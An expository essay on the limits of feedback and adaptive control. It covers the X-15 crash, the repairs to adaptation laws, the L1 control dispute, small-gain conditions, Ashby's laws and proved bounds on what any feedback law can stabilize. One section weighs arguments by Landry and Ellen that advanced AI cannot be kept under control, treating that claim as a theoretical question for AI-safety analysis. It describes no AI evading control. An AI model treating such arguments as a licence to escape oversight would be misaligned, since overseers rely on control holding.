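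That conclusion goes well beyond what the test showed. The simulated failure was a loss of actuator effectiveness, the kind of uncertainty that the new controller's equations include. The stability analysis also linearizes the aircraft's motion around the commanded path, and an aircraft in a spin is far from that path. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious, stating that the interplay between controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

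Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from the MH-96-induced oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they trace the accident back to the arcing equipment, which nobody had required to pass environmental tests. They also list a cockpit instrument that displayed different quantities in two modes, a pilot who probably misread it, and ground controllers who kept reporting that the flight looked good. They judge that the aircraft could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared. Disengaging the MH-96 when the pilot switched to manual control would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

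### Four repairs to the adaptation law

During the 1980s researchers modified the adaptation laws to stop gains from drifting. The reactor shows what they had to fix. Add a disturbance w of at most 1 to its equation, so that dx/dt = a x + u + w. The derivative of the Lyapunov function becomes

dV/dt = −e² + e w

V still falls whenever the tracking error e is larger than 1 in magnitude. When e is smaller than that, V can rise, and because V also contains the gain error, the gain can drift indefinitely while the tracking error stays small.

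A controller with a **dead zone** stops adapting when the error is small enough to be caused by the disturbance alone. For example, it might use dk/dt = γ e x when |e| is above 2 degrees and hold k constant otherwise. Above 2 degrees, V falls by at least 2 per hour. Below 2 degrees, k is constant, so V has the same value when the error leaves this band as when it entered. V started at 16 in the earlier numerical run, so the error could spend at most 8 hours in total outside the band.

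With a fixed dead zone, the designer must know a limit on the disturbance beforehand and accept errors of up to 2 degrees even when there is no disturbance. A fixed dead zone also isn't enough for neglected dynamics, because the discrepancy they cause grows with the inputs the controller applies.

**Leakage.** This repair, also called sigma-modification, adds a weak pull toward zero:

dk/dt = γ(e x − σk)

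If the gain error becomes large, the pull outweighs the effect of the disturbance and V falls. All signals stay bounded, and the designer doesn't need to know a limit on the disturbance or on the correct gain. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such modifications to regularization in machine learning, which penalizes large parameters.

But the pull on the gain continues even when there is almost no deviation. In the earlier run, the reactor ended in that state with a gain of 8. With γ = 1 and σ = 0.01, the gain would then fall below 3 after about four days, making the reactor unstable again. In an ideal simulation with no disturbance, the deviation returns on about the tenth day, peaks near 2.3 degrees and pushes the gain back up. These bursts shrink over time, and the reactor eventually settles 0.17 degrees from its target.

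Other versions reduce this drawback. One makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so that it fades as the error shrinks. Another turns the leak on only when the parameters exceed a known limit. Dydek and colleagues used a law of this type in their X-15 design.

**Projection** keeps the original law but stops the gain at the edge of an allowed range. If the correct gain lies inside the range, blocking an outward step can't increase V. The tracking error still converges to zero when there is no disturbance. A disturbance can't make the gain drift past the edge.

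The designer has to know a range that contains the correct gain and excludes gains that would make the loop unstable because of the neglected dynamics. In the Rohrs example the correct gain is 1 and the limit is about 17, which leaves a wide margin. In other plants the correct gain may itself be too high. Even if the loop is stable at every constant gain in the range, it can still be unstable while the gain is changing, as the run with the fast command showed.

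*Robust Adaptive Control w/ applications in flight control* (Hussain, 2019) presents a theorem that fills this gap for linear plants with constant coefficients whose state variables are all measured. The proof treats the changing gain as a feedback element known only to stay within fixed limits. If a matrix built from the plant, the neglected dynamics and those limits satisfies a condition at every frequency, then all signals stay bounded from any starting state, provided the gains start within their limits. The designer therefore needs some model of the neglected dynamics to check the condition, even though the controller doesn't use one. Earlier global results covered only a narrow class of neglected dynamics. The title of an early version of this work, from 2013, presented it as a counter to Rohrs's counterexample.

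**Normalization.** The controller divides each update by a measure of how large the recent signals have been:

dk/dt = γ e x / m²

The simplest choice of m for the reactor is m² = 1 + x², while more general designs also include past inputs and outputs. Dividing by m helps with discrepancies that grow with the signals. For example, the delayed cooling causes a discrepancy of u(t−1) − u(t), which is never more than twice the largest recent input, so after division by m it behaves like a bounded disturbance.

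Normalization alone does not stop drift, because a small constant error still pushes the gain in one direction, so designers usually combine it with a dead zone, leakage or projection. Theorems for these combinations show that all signals stay bounded as long as the neglected dynamics are small enough relative to those signals.

The drawback is that learning is slow when the plant is far from its target. In the earlier run, the deviation peaked at 5 degrees. With m² = 1 + x² and the same γ, the gain can't rise by more than 1 per hour, and the deviation peaks at about 370 degrees before the gain is large enough to reduce it. A larger γ lowers this peak but also speeds up adaptation when the signals are small.

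According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, all this work aims to keep signals bounded and errors proportional to the size of the perturbations. This is weaker than the convergence to zero in the original theorems, and for neglected dynamics it still holds only if those dynamics are small. None of the repairs lets the designer leave out an arbitrary part of the plant.

### L1 adaptive control

Fast adaptation limits transients but can leave the loop with a high gain, so that even a short delay makes it unstable. With a = 3 and a gain of 8, the reactor stays stable if its cooling acts up to 9.6 minutes late. Engineers call this limit the time-delay margin. With a gain of 43, which the reactor reached when γ was 100, the margin is only 2.1 minutes.

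Naira Hovakimyan, Chengyu Cao and others developed L1 adaptive control to avoid this trade-off. The controller estimates the needed correction very quickly, but a low-pass filter removes the fast part before the correction reaches the actuator. According to the University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, this separates adaptation from robustness, so adaptation can be arbitrarily fast while the time-delay margin stays above a fixed positive value. The theory also gives performance bounds in advance for both transient and steady operation. The designer chooses the filter's bandwidth using the L1 norm, which measures how much a system can amplify a bounded signal and gives the method its name.

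*L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) presents L1 adaptive control as suitable for applications such as transport and nuclear plants. One goal was to keep damaged aircraft flyable. According to *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications* (2021), the first two to four seconds after a failure are critical, so the designers wanted fast adaptation. This speed was partly a way to meet their first objective, which was to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions covered by wind-tunnel data, where the models are accurate. Returning the aircraft to normal flight was a later objective.

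Engineers also flight-tested an L1 controller under conditions based on the Rohrs counterexample. They added the controller to the existing control loop of a small unmanned aircraft, and the loop remained stable and predictable both in simulations with the real hardware and in the air. Later tests, which Hovakimyan has described in lectures, included piloted aircraft.

Several adaptive control specialists dispute that the filter adds anything. *L1-Adaptive Control*, an analysis of a simple plant with measured states, found that adding the filter to a standard model reference controller worsened performance and robust stability. *What is L1 adaptive control* notes that filters were already common in adaptive control, and calls some comparisons that favour L1 misleading because they do not show what causes the improvement.

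Ortega and Panteley make a more fundamental objection in *L1–“Adaptive” Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*. They prove that the L1 controller they study is the same as a fixed proportional-integral (PI) controller plus a disturbance that dies out. A PI controller responds to the current error and its accumulated total. If the PI controller does not stabilize the plant, neither does the L1 controller.

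The reactor shows how this can happen. Write its equation as dx/dt = −x + u + h, where h collects everything the designer doesn't know, including the unknown a. Suppose the estimator is so fast that it always has the exact value, h = dx/dt + x − u. The ideal correction is u = −h, and a low-pass filter with bandwidth ω applies it gradually:

du/dt = −ω(u + h) = −ω(dx/dt + x)

Integrating both sides gives, apart from a constant,

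u = −ω x − ω ∫x dt

which is a PI controller with both gains equal to ω. The adaptation rate γ has disappeared from the equation, which supports the proponents' claim that faster adaptation need not reduce the loop's tolerance for delay. But so has any lasting estimate of a. The controller keeps correcting for h without learning which part of it comes from the reactor and which from outside.

The resulting loop is stable only if ω is greater than a. A designer who sets ω = 4 can control a reactor with a = 3 but not one with a = 5, so choosing the filter requires knowing an upper limit on a, just as choosing a fixed gain does. Successful flights show that an L1 controller can work on a real aircraft. To show that its adaptive part was responsible for the success, engineers would have to fly the equivalent PI controller under the same conditions.

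## Does control theory treat the complexity of the world as noise?

In the L1 example, h stood for everything the designer didn't know. Most stability proofs contain a similar term for the difference between the model and the real plant. This term may be small for a reactor, but for an agent in an open environment it covers most of the world, so the value of a proof depends on what it assumes about that term.

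### The objection

Forrest Landry, a philosopher who doubts that anyone can keep advanced AI under control, points out that a control model has to be simpler than the world, so somebody must decide which aspects of the world to include. In a LessWrong discussion under the post *What If Alignment Is Not Enough*, Landry calls this choice an abstraction problem, different in kind from the problem of modelling. Engineers can improve a model by fitting it to data, but the fit reveals little about a variable that nobody thought to measure. Adding a second layer of control to supervise the first doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody also has to decide what that layer's model includes.

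Landry gives the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, although the company and its regulator had procedures to prevent such failures. Landry suggests that a text message may have distracted a worker, who then forgot the bolts. Landry concludes from cases like this that every unintended engineering disaster reveals a factor that the control theory in use had left out, and adds that with AI, nobody can count on the number of relevant unknown factors ever going down.

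The example is weaker than the argument. Everyone involved knew that the bolts mattered, so the failure was in carrying out a procedure, not in choosing the variables. After an accident, people can also nearly always name something the safeguards missed, but that doesn't show how often safeguards fail.

In *Limits to Control*, Remmelt Ellen (2025) divides control into steps: detecting effects, modeling them, simulating where they lead, comparing the result with the controller's goal, and correcting the difference. Each step loses something. Sensors register a small part of the environment, models compress that input, simulations can run slower than events, and corrections arrive late. Ellen calls a limit fundamental if it follows from physics or from how the system transmits information, so that better engineering could not remove it.

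The two arguments combine into a strong objection when applied to the equations of control theory. A proof must account for whatever the model omits, and it does so with a term assumed to be random or small. But the omitted part of the world includes people, institutions and other machines, which respond to what the controller does. If control theorists treat these responses as noise, their guarantees do not apply to those responses.

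### Three assumptions about the leftover

Take the reactor with a = 1.2 and the law u = −0.9 x, and let r(t) stand for everything the model omits:

x(t+1) = 0.3 x(t) + r(t)

Squaring both sides gives

x(t+1)² = 0.09 x(t)² + 0.6 x(t) r(t) + r(t)²

The middle term is positive when the leftover pushes the state further in the direction it has already deviated. Stability proofs make one of three assumptions about r, which differ mainly in how they affect this term.

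Suppose first that r is independent random noise with mean zero and variance 1. The middle term then averages to zero, because r is as likely to oppose the deviation as to reinforce it. The average of x² settles at 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10, so a typical deviation is a little over one degree. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* makes a slightly weaker assumption, that the next disturbance has an expected value of zero and a fixed variance given everything observed so far. This still excludes a world that reacts to the controller, because a reaction would make the expected disturbance depend on what the controller had done.

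The second assumption is that r never exceeds 1 in size. The state then settles within the same 1.43 degrees even if the middle term is as harmful as possible at every step. The argument does not require r to be random, so even an opponent who watches the reactor and always chooses the most damaging r within this limit cannot hold the deviation above 1.43 degrees. *Estimated optimality and robustness of nonlinear adaptive control systems under bounded disturbances* (2025) contains an example of this type. It adds an unknown term to a linear plant. The term may depend on the state, the input and the time, but its size stays below a fixed number. An adaptive law with leakage towards a prior guess of the gains then brings the state into a bounded region and keeps it there.

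A fixed limit can therefore cover complicated and even hostile behaviour, but not a response that keeps growing as the state or the input grows, such as the discrepancy the delayed cooling caused.

The third assumption allows such growth but limits its rate by requiring |r| to be at most c|x| + d, for some constants c and d. Suppose c = 0.8 and d = 0. In the worst case r = 0.8 x, so the middle term is 0.48 x² and the last term is 0.64 x². Adding the first term gives 1.21 x², so the deviation grows by 10 per cent per step. A deviation of 1 degree passes 100 degrees within fifty steps. If instead r = −0.8 x, the leftover has the same size but opposes the deviation, and the state dies out. A proof that uses only the size of the leftover has to allow for the worst direction.

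### The small-gain condition

When d is zero, the guarantee holds if c is less than 0.7. The leftover stays within 1 as long as the deviation stays within 1/c, and a leftover within 1 keeps the deviation within 1.43 if it starts there. The argument therefore works if 1.43 is less than 1/c, which gives the limit of 0.7. With c = 0.5, for example, the leftover can't exceed 1 unless the deviation exceeds 2, and the deviation stays within 1.43. With c = 0.8, the deviation has to stay within 1.25, but a leftover of 1 can push it to 1.43, so the argument fails.

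The general version compares largest values. Let X be the largest deviation up to some time, and R the largest leftover. Then

X ≤ |x(0)| + 1.43 R

R ≤ c X + d

Substituting the second line into the first gives

X ≤ (|x(0)| + 1.43 d) / (1 − 1.43 c)

as long as 1.43 c is less than 1. Engineers call 1.43 and c gains, since each is a factor by which one signal can amplify another. The **small-gain condition** is that the product of the gains around the loop is less than one. It is also necessary if the designer knows nothing about r except this limit, because one permitted leftover is r = c x, and with c at 0.7 or above it keeps the deviation from shrinking.

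Because the derivation uses only largest values, r can depend on the plant's whole history, not just its current state. Even if that dependence runs through a thousand hidden variables that affect one another, the condition on c is the same. The condition limits how strongly the omitted part of the world responds, however complex that part is.

Finding c is difficult. Suppose the reactor has outside disturbances of at most 1, plus a side reaction that starts only when the reactor is more than 2 degrees too hot and then adds 0.8x to the deviation at each step. In normal operation the deviation never exceeds 1.43 degrees, so the side reaction never starts, and even a century of operating records would be no different from those of a plant without it. If one unusual push then raises the deviation to 3 degrees and no disturbances follow, the deviation falls to 0.9 and then 0.27 without the side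 reaction, but with it rises to 3.3, then 3.6, and reaches 20 after twenty steps.

If the side reaction acted at every temperature, the deviation would already be growing and the engineers would notice it. They can also check whether the residual is correlated with past states and inputs, since a correlation would show that it isn't independent noise. But this check covers only states the plant has visited, and a good controller keeps the plant within a narrow range of states.

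### Models that do call it noise

Much of control theory does treat the complexity of the world as noise. *Recursive Computation of the MPUM* (Willems, 2007) describes the error terms in the usual models for fitting dynamics to data as "random variables to account for unobserved inputs, measurement noise, modeling errors, etc." These models therefore treat modeling errors in the same way as sensor noise. Self-tuning regulators rely on these models.

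One defence is that the randomness is only a device for calculation. The Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a state from noisy measurements, can be derived without probabilities, by finding the disturbances with the smallest sum of squares that would explain the observations. Willems (2004) notes that, for discrete-time filtering over a finite period, this leads to the same formulas as maximum likelihood with normally distributed disturbances. An engineer can therefore use the filter without believing that the world is random. But this justifies the formulas as a way to explain past data, and gives no assurance about what happens when the part of the world the model leaves out reacts to the next input.

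The difference matters even for a controller that is optimal in theory. A linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator minimizes a total of squared deviations and squared inputs. If it measures every state variable exactly, it tolerates either an extra phase lag of 60 degrees (a sixth of a cycle) or a halving of the loop's gain. When the measurements are noisy, the designer adds a Kalman filter. The combination, called an LQG regulator, is optimal on average for normally distributed random disturbances. Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* showed by a counterexample with two state variables that an LQG regulator has no guaranteed tolerance for error.

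When the cost weights and noise intensities in Doyle's example all equal one, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is about 6 per cent stronger than the model assumes, even though the designer knows the noise statistics exactly. Other weights and intensities make this tolerance arbitrarily small. The extra actuator strength adds an error of 0.06u, where u is the control input. This error grows with u, and a controller designed only for independent noise has no protection against it. The Rohrs counterexample showed the same weakness in adaptive controllers.

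### Proofs that keep the two apart

Not all control theory treats the complexity of the world as noise. Robust control represents whatever the model omits as a separate term, allows that term to respond to the controller, and calculates how strong the response can be before the loop may become unstable. Some adaptive control theory does the same.

In *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, for instance, the unmodelled term may be as large as δ(1 + |Y| + |U|), where Y and U contain recent outputs and inputs. Even when δ is below the threshold for stability, the proof no longer shows that the average squared tracking error converges to the noise variance, only that it exceeds that variance by at most a constant times δ^(4/(d+2)), where d is the number of model parameters.

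That limit on the excess is proportional to δ with two parameters, but with a thousand, making the model a hundred times more accurate lowers the limit by less than 2 per cent. The real error may fall much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A bigger neural network is not always safer either, because it may leave a smaller discrepancy but can also lower the threshold that the discrepancy has to stay under.

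A slightly wrong model also has a lasting effect on cost in LQ control. *Regret* is the total extra cost a learner incurs compared with a controller that knew the plant from the start. With a correct model, regret can grow much more slowly than time, so the average extra cost per step approaches zero. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) analyses a learner that builds its model from a somewhat mistaken set of components. Its regret includes a term proportional to time, so it may keep incurring extra cost for as long as it runs, though the extra cost per step shrinks as the mistake shrinks. While data are scarce, a nearly correct set of components can still be better than none, because the learner has less to find out.

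### Can a controller do without the bound?

The small-gain condition requires the designer to know how strongly the hidden part of the plant interacts with the rest. Karafyllis and Krstic (2026), in *Beyond Nonlinear Small-Gain Design*, illustrate this with a measured variable y and a hidden variable w:

dw/dt = −p w + θ₁ y

dy/dt = θ₂ w + b u + d

The controller measures only y. If all the constants are positive, then under the law u = −k y the gain from y to w is θ₁/p and the gain from w to y is θ₂/(b k). Their product is less than one if k is greater than θ₁θ₂/(p b). To choose k, a designer must know this ratio or an upper bound on it.

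Karafyllis and Krstic's controller raises its own gain whenever |y| is outside a dead zone, whose size the designer chooses. The gain also increases steeply with |y|, which counters large deviations before adaptation has caught up. They prove that y ends up within the dead zone and that all signals stay bounded. The disturbances and unknown parameters must be bounded, but the designer does not need to know the bounds.

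In their simulation, θ₁ = 10, θ₂ = 20, p = 1 and b = 0.1, so a fixed gain would have to exceed 2,000. Their formulas imply that the controller's gain near the target started at about 1,350, which was too low for stability, and settled at about 3,100. The measured variable came within 0.01 of zero, even under a persistent sinusoidal disturbance of amplitude 3.

The hidden part can have infinitely many state variables. The same controller works when w is the temperature along a heated rod, a signal travelling down a line with an unknown delay, or the motion of a damped wave. *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems* (2026) extends the method to plants whose variables form a chain, in which the input acts on the last variable and influences the others through it.

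These results are strong evidence against the claim that complexity as such makes control theory fail, but they depend on conditions. The hidden part must be stable on its own, meaning that an energy-like function of w falls when y and the disturbances are zero. Its effect on y can grow at most in proportion to its size. The input must act on y in a known direction, with a strength that never fades to zero.

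In the basic version, the input must also act on y directly. The Rohrs plant fails this requirement because its neglected dynamics lie between the input and the output. That loop became unstable at a gain of about 17, so raising the gain into the thousands would worsen the instability. The method also depends on continuous time. In the discrete-time reactor, a gain of 3,100 would multiply the deviation by about −3,100 at every step.

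The guarantee is also weaker for the hidden part. Its final size depends on θ₁ and on the disturbances acting on it, and the designer knows neither. If w is the variable people care about, holding y on target may not be enough.

Karafyllis and Krstic remove the numerical bound but keep assumptions about the form of the unknown. Landry's argument still holds only against these assumptions. No theorem can establish that the real leftover belongs to the class the theorem assumes, and the example of the side reaction shows that operating data may not establish it either.

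Landry's conclusion is still too strong, because an engineer can put an upper bound on the combined effect of omitted factors without listing them or knowing which are relevant. For example, conservation of energy limits the heat that all possible side reactions in a sealed vessel can release, including ones nobody has thought of. That limit is useful, but nobody has a comparable law for how strongly a market or a population will respond to an agent.

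### Requisite variety

People who doubt that humans could control more capable systems often appeal to the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Ashby worked in cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in machines and living things. His law concerns a regulator that responds to disturbances to keep the outcome constant.

Suppose a regulator faces 12 possible disturbances and has 3 possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator must then use at least one response for 4 or more disturbances, which produce at least 4 different outcomes. It can reduce the number of outcomes below 4 only if it has more responses. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) repeats the slogan for this limit, that only variety can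 destroy variety.

Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, related the law of requisite variety to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. The law is therefore an odd support for the objection that control theory treats the world's complexity as noise, because the law also represents the world as a source of noise. In Ashby's scheme, the disturbance comes first and the regulator responds to it, but the disturbance does not react to the regulator.

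The law also assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes, which isn't true in many plants. A thousand separate sources of heat affect the reactor only through their total, so the controller doesn't need to distinguish them.

Moreover, the law counts outcomes without considering how far apart they are. Suppose the reactor's controller has just two responses, cooling by 2 degrees when the deviation is positive and heating by 2 degrees otherwise:

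x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) ± 2 + w(t+1)

If the disturbance stays between −1 and 1 and the deviation starts within 3 degrees, the deviation remains within 3 degrees forever. From a deviation of 3, the next value lies between 0.6 and 2.6, and from just above zero it lies between about −3 and −1. The disturbance and the outcome can each take infinitely many values, but two responses are enough to keep the reactor safe, and more would only narrow the range in which the deviation stays.

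Two inputs would not be enough if a were 5. Without control, starting points spread over one degree would spread over 5^t degrees after t steps. A given sequence of inputs moves all of these points by the same amount, so it does not bring them closer together. With N possible inputs at each step there are only N^t sequences, so the controller can keep every case within a fixed range only if N is at least 5. Adding a thousand variables that decay on their own would not change this minimum. So there is a limit of the kind Ashby described, but for a linear plant it depends on how fast the unstable parts grow, not on the total number of states.

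### The good regulator theorem

The other work people often appeal to is a 1970 article by Roger Conant and Ashby, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Read literally, the title would mean that a controller needs a model as rich as the system it controls, which no controller in an open environment could have. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* revisits the article in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory.

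The theorem itself is much weaker. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. They prove that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Their "model" is just a rule that assigns a response to each state. The law u = −0.9 x is such a model, although it cannot predict the reactor's temperature. Several states may share a response, so a regulator that never varies its response also qualifies if that response is best in every state.

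Alicea and colleagues describe a more demanding ideal, in which the states of the regulator and of the system correspond one to one, and find that it is harder to meet when the system is irregular. In their main example, signals from the system build up and reach the regulator in bursts, like avalanches on a sandpile, and the regulator recovers only if enough time passes between bursts. This is a plausible difficulty for a controller in an open environment, but it does not follow from Conant and Ashby's theorem.

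The internal model principle, which Alicea and colleagues trace to work by Francis and Wonham in 1976, is a closer counterpart to the title in control theory. A linear controller can cancel a persistent disturbance exactly, even when the plant's parameters are slightly off, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Under a constant push of 1, for example, the law u = −0.9 x leaves the reactor 1.43 degrees too hot. A PI controller removes this error because its accumulated term acts as a model of a constant disturbance, and it works equally well whether the cause is the weather or a leaking valve.

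### Simple controllers and complex plants

One commenter on *What If Alignment Is Not Enough* replied that people already operate many complicated systems with very low failure rates, and saw no reason why small errors should compound when a controller can keep cancelling them. Feedback cancels errors in this way. The law u = −0.9 x involves no modelling or simulation while it runs, so it skips two of the five steps on Ellen's list. Similarly, a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without representing the furniture, the people or the weather.

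The reply refutes the idea that a controller must be as complex as its plant, but it does not show that simple control works everywhere. The thermostat's task is easy because the room's temperature drifts slowly, the furniture does not heat up by itself, and nothing in the room responds strongly to the radiator. These properties are informal versions of the conditions in the small-gain argument.

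Detection and correction, the first and last steps on Ellen's list, are harder to omit. If the second vessel from the earlier example has no thermometer and affects nothing that has one, its temperature can grow by 10 per cent per step while every instrument shows a perfect result. No feedback law can correct a deviation that never influences a measurement. A late correction can also do harm, as the delayed cooling did.

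Engineers can also change the plant they control. They insulate a vessel, add a missing thermometer, or replace a reaction that proves too violent. Part of the good record of simple controllers therefore comes from plants that engineers designed to be easy to control. The designer of an agent for an open environment can change only a small part of that environment.

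## How much uncertainty can any feedback controller handle?

The failures described so far came from particular designs, and a better design might avoid them. For instance, a fixed gain stabilizes the Rohrs plant, which the adaptive controllers failed to do. In the late 1990s, the control theorist Lei Guo and colleagues began looking for limits that hold for every possible feedback law. *Feedback and Uncertainty* (Guo, 2019) defines the capability of feedback as what the class of all possible feedback laws can and cannot do.

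### One unknown curve

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied the plant

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

where y is a single number, w is a disturbance with some finite limit, and f is an unknown function. The reactor is the special case f(y) = 1.2y. The feedback law may use unlimited memory and computing time.

To measure how much the designer doesn't know, they used a generalized Lipschitz norm:

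‖f‖ = lim (α → ∞) sup |f(x) − f(y)| / (|x − y| + α)

The supremum is over all pairs of points. The large α in the denominator makes jumps and short steep stretches negligible, so ‖f‖ measures only how steep f is over long distances. Apart from borderline cases, ‖f‖ is at most L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + c for some constant c. The reactor has ‖f‖ = 1.2.

If L is below 1, every plant in this class stays bounded without any control. Xie and Guo proved that feedback raises this limit to exactly 3/2 + √2, or about 2.914. Below that value, a single feedback law keeps the state bounded for every f in the class, every starting state and every bounded disturbance. At or above it, for any feedback law and any starting state, some f in the class makes the state unbounded.

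The limit applies only to the unknown part of the plant. A designer with a nominal model f₀ can subtract f₀(y) from the input, which leaves the model's error f − f₀ in place of f. A feedback controller can therefore stabilize a plant with a slope of 50 if the slope of the model's error is at most 2.

A simple controller achieves the limit. At each step it finds the past state nearest to the current one and uses the value of f there as its estimate of f at the current state. It calculates that past value, apart from the disturbance, by subtracting the input it applied then from the state that followed. It then chooses an input that cancels the estimate and steers towards the target if the current state is close to a past one. Otherwise it steers towards the middle of the range of states visited so far, where the next state is least likely to fall outside that range.

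A bounded state must keep returning close to its earlier values, so the estimates eventually become good. The remaining tracking error depends only on the disturbances and on any jumps in f. The controller stores every observation, but Xie and Guo note that an engineer could divide the range into small intervals and keep one observation for each, which would make the errors slightly larger.

### Where 3/2 + √2 comes from

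Suppose the states visited so far cover a range of width R(n), and the latest state extended that range by d(n). The nearest earlier state is then d(n) away, so the estimate of f can be wrong by L d(n), plus constants that matter little when deviations are large. The next state can miss the middle of the range by the same amount, which puts it outside the range by

d(n+1) = L d(n) − R(n)/2

The range grows by d(n) at each such step. Subtracting the equation for the previous step therefore gives

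d(n+1) = (L + 1/2) d(n) − L d(n−1)

Solutions of the form zⁿ require z² − (L + 1/2)z + L = 0. If L is between 1 and 3/2 + √2, this equation has no real roots, so d(n) oscillates and eventually turns negative. The next state then lands inside the range, which ends the escape. At 3/2 + √2 the roots become real, and d(n) can stay positive and grow forever.

The table starts with an unexpected step of size 1 and follows the worst case for two slopes.

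| Step | New territory, L = 2.5 | New territory, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 26.9 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 56.4 |
| 7 | 9.1 | 116.6 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 238.9 |
| 9 | none | 486.4 |

With L = 2.5, the range stops growing at 42 times the size of the first step. With L = 2.9, just below the limit, it grows for 52 steps and reaches nearly a trillion times the size of the first step. The state stays bounded, as the theorem guarantees, but a range that large would destroy any physical plant. With L = 3, above the limit, the amount added to the range eventually doubles at every step.

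The same equation shows why no other controller does better. When the state enters new territory, the value of f there could still be anywhere in an interval of length 2L d(n). Whatever input the controller chooses, one end of that interval sends the next state at least L d(n) from the middle of the range. Xie and Guo choose that end every time and then join the chosen values with straight lines. This gives a single function, fixed in advance for the given control law, so the plant does not have to react to the controller's choices while it runs. The construction works only if every input can be predicted, and their definition of feedback excludes laws that choose inputs at random.

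Extra knowledge about f raises the limit. If the designer knows that f(−y) = f(y), each observation of f at y also gives its value at −y. The controller can then aim for zero, and the recurrence becomes d(n+1) = L d(n) − L d(n−1), which raises the limit to 4.

### Many coupled variables

The limit falls when the next output depends on more than the current one. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, gives an impossibility condition for plants in which f depends on the last p outputs:

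L + 1/2 ≥ (1 + 1/p)(pL)^(1/(p+1))

When p = 1, this condition becomes L ≥ 3/2 + √2. When p = 2, control is already impossible once the slope L reaches about 1.8. Guo left open whether feedback can handle all smaller slopes, and listed exact limits for high-dimensional plants among the field's unsolved problems.

In *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (August 2026), Liu found how the limit behaves when the state has d coupled variables. The plant's equation is the same as before, but x, u and w are now lists of d numbers, and every component of f may depend on every component of x. The controller can act on each variable directly.

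In several dimensions the visited states no longer fill an interval, so the earlier argument fails. Liu replaces it with an escape game between a controller and an adversary. At each turn the controller chooses an input u, then the adversary chooses a response r, and the state moves to u + r. The response stands for f(x) plus the disturbance. The distance between any two responses may be at most L times the distance between the corresponding states, plus some finite constant. The adversary wins if it makes the state unbounded while obeying this rule.

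Martin's Borel determinacy theorem, a result from set theory, implies that one of the two players has a winning strategy. Liu shows that the same player wins from every starting history, and a larger L can only help the adversary, so the winner changes at a single slope, Γ_d. This result also applies to the original control problem, because an adversary's winning play can always be extended to a function f defined everywhere. One feedback law, designed without knowledge of L or the size of the disturbances, works for every L below Γ_d. When L is at or above Γ_d, every law fails on some plant, even without disturbances.

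For large d, with natural logarithms,

Γ_d = 1 + (log d)/(2d) + terms of order (log log d)/d

| Number of variables | What is proved about the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 3/2 + √2, about 2.914 |
| 2 | at least 1.4, at most 2.914 |
| 100 | above 1, below 1.141 |
| 1,000 | above 1, below 1.01975 |

A plant with a slope below 1 stays bounded without control, so the best possible feedback law for 1,000 coupled variables raises the slope at which the plant can be kept bounded by less than 2 per cent. The leading term of the formula would give a limit of about 1.0035, but this estimate is unreliable because the proved bounds on the remaining terms are much larger than the leading term at this size.

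The limit is so low because a high-dimensional state can keep moving in new directions. On a line, a state can reach new values only beyond the two ends of the range already visited. In 1,000 dimensions, each response can push the state at right angles to all recent states and responses. The controller can't cancel this push because past data don't show whether it will be forwards or backwards along that direction, so the deviation grows by a factor of about L. New directions run out after roughly d steps, when the deviation has grown by about L^d. If this factor is large enough, the oldest states are so small in comparison that the adversary can reuse their directions. The leading term of the formula corresponds to L^d being about √d.

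Explicit controllers don't always reach the limit. With two variables, a nearest-neighbour law that always aims for the starting state is guaranteed to work up to a slope of 1.4. Liu's formula for the same law gives about 1.156 with three variables and 1.0007 with ten. The determinacy argument proves that a better law exists wherever Γ_d is higher, but gives no practical way to compute one.

### Plants that grow faster than a straight line

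The function y² has no finite Lipschitz norm, because it keeps getting steeper. A controller that knows the form of such a function can still cope with it up to a point. Take the plant

y(t+1) = a yᵇ + u(t) + w(t+1)

where yᵇ keeps the sign of y when y is negative. Guo describes the case in which the designer knows b but not a, and the noise is Gaussian. If b is below 4, a self-tuning regulator based on least squares stabilizes the plant. If b is 4 or more, then under every feedback law there is a positive probability that the state grows faster than exponentially. The same limit holds for bounded disturbances.

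To see where the 4 comes from, suppose the disturbance is at most 1 in size. After a transition from a state of size Y₁, the controller knows a to within about 1/Y₁ᵇ. If the next state has size Y₂, the error in predicting a yᵇ can be as large as (Y₂/Y₁)ᵇ, and this becomes the size of the following state. Let ℓ(n) be the logarithm of the size at step n. Then, in the worst case,

ℓ(n+1) = b(ℓ(n) − ℓ(n−1))

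If ℓ grows by a constant factor z at each step, then b = z²/(z − 1). For z > 1, the minimum of this expression is 4, at z = 2. Such growth therefore cannot continue if b is below 4. At b = 4, the number of digits in the state can double at every step.

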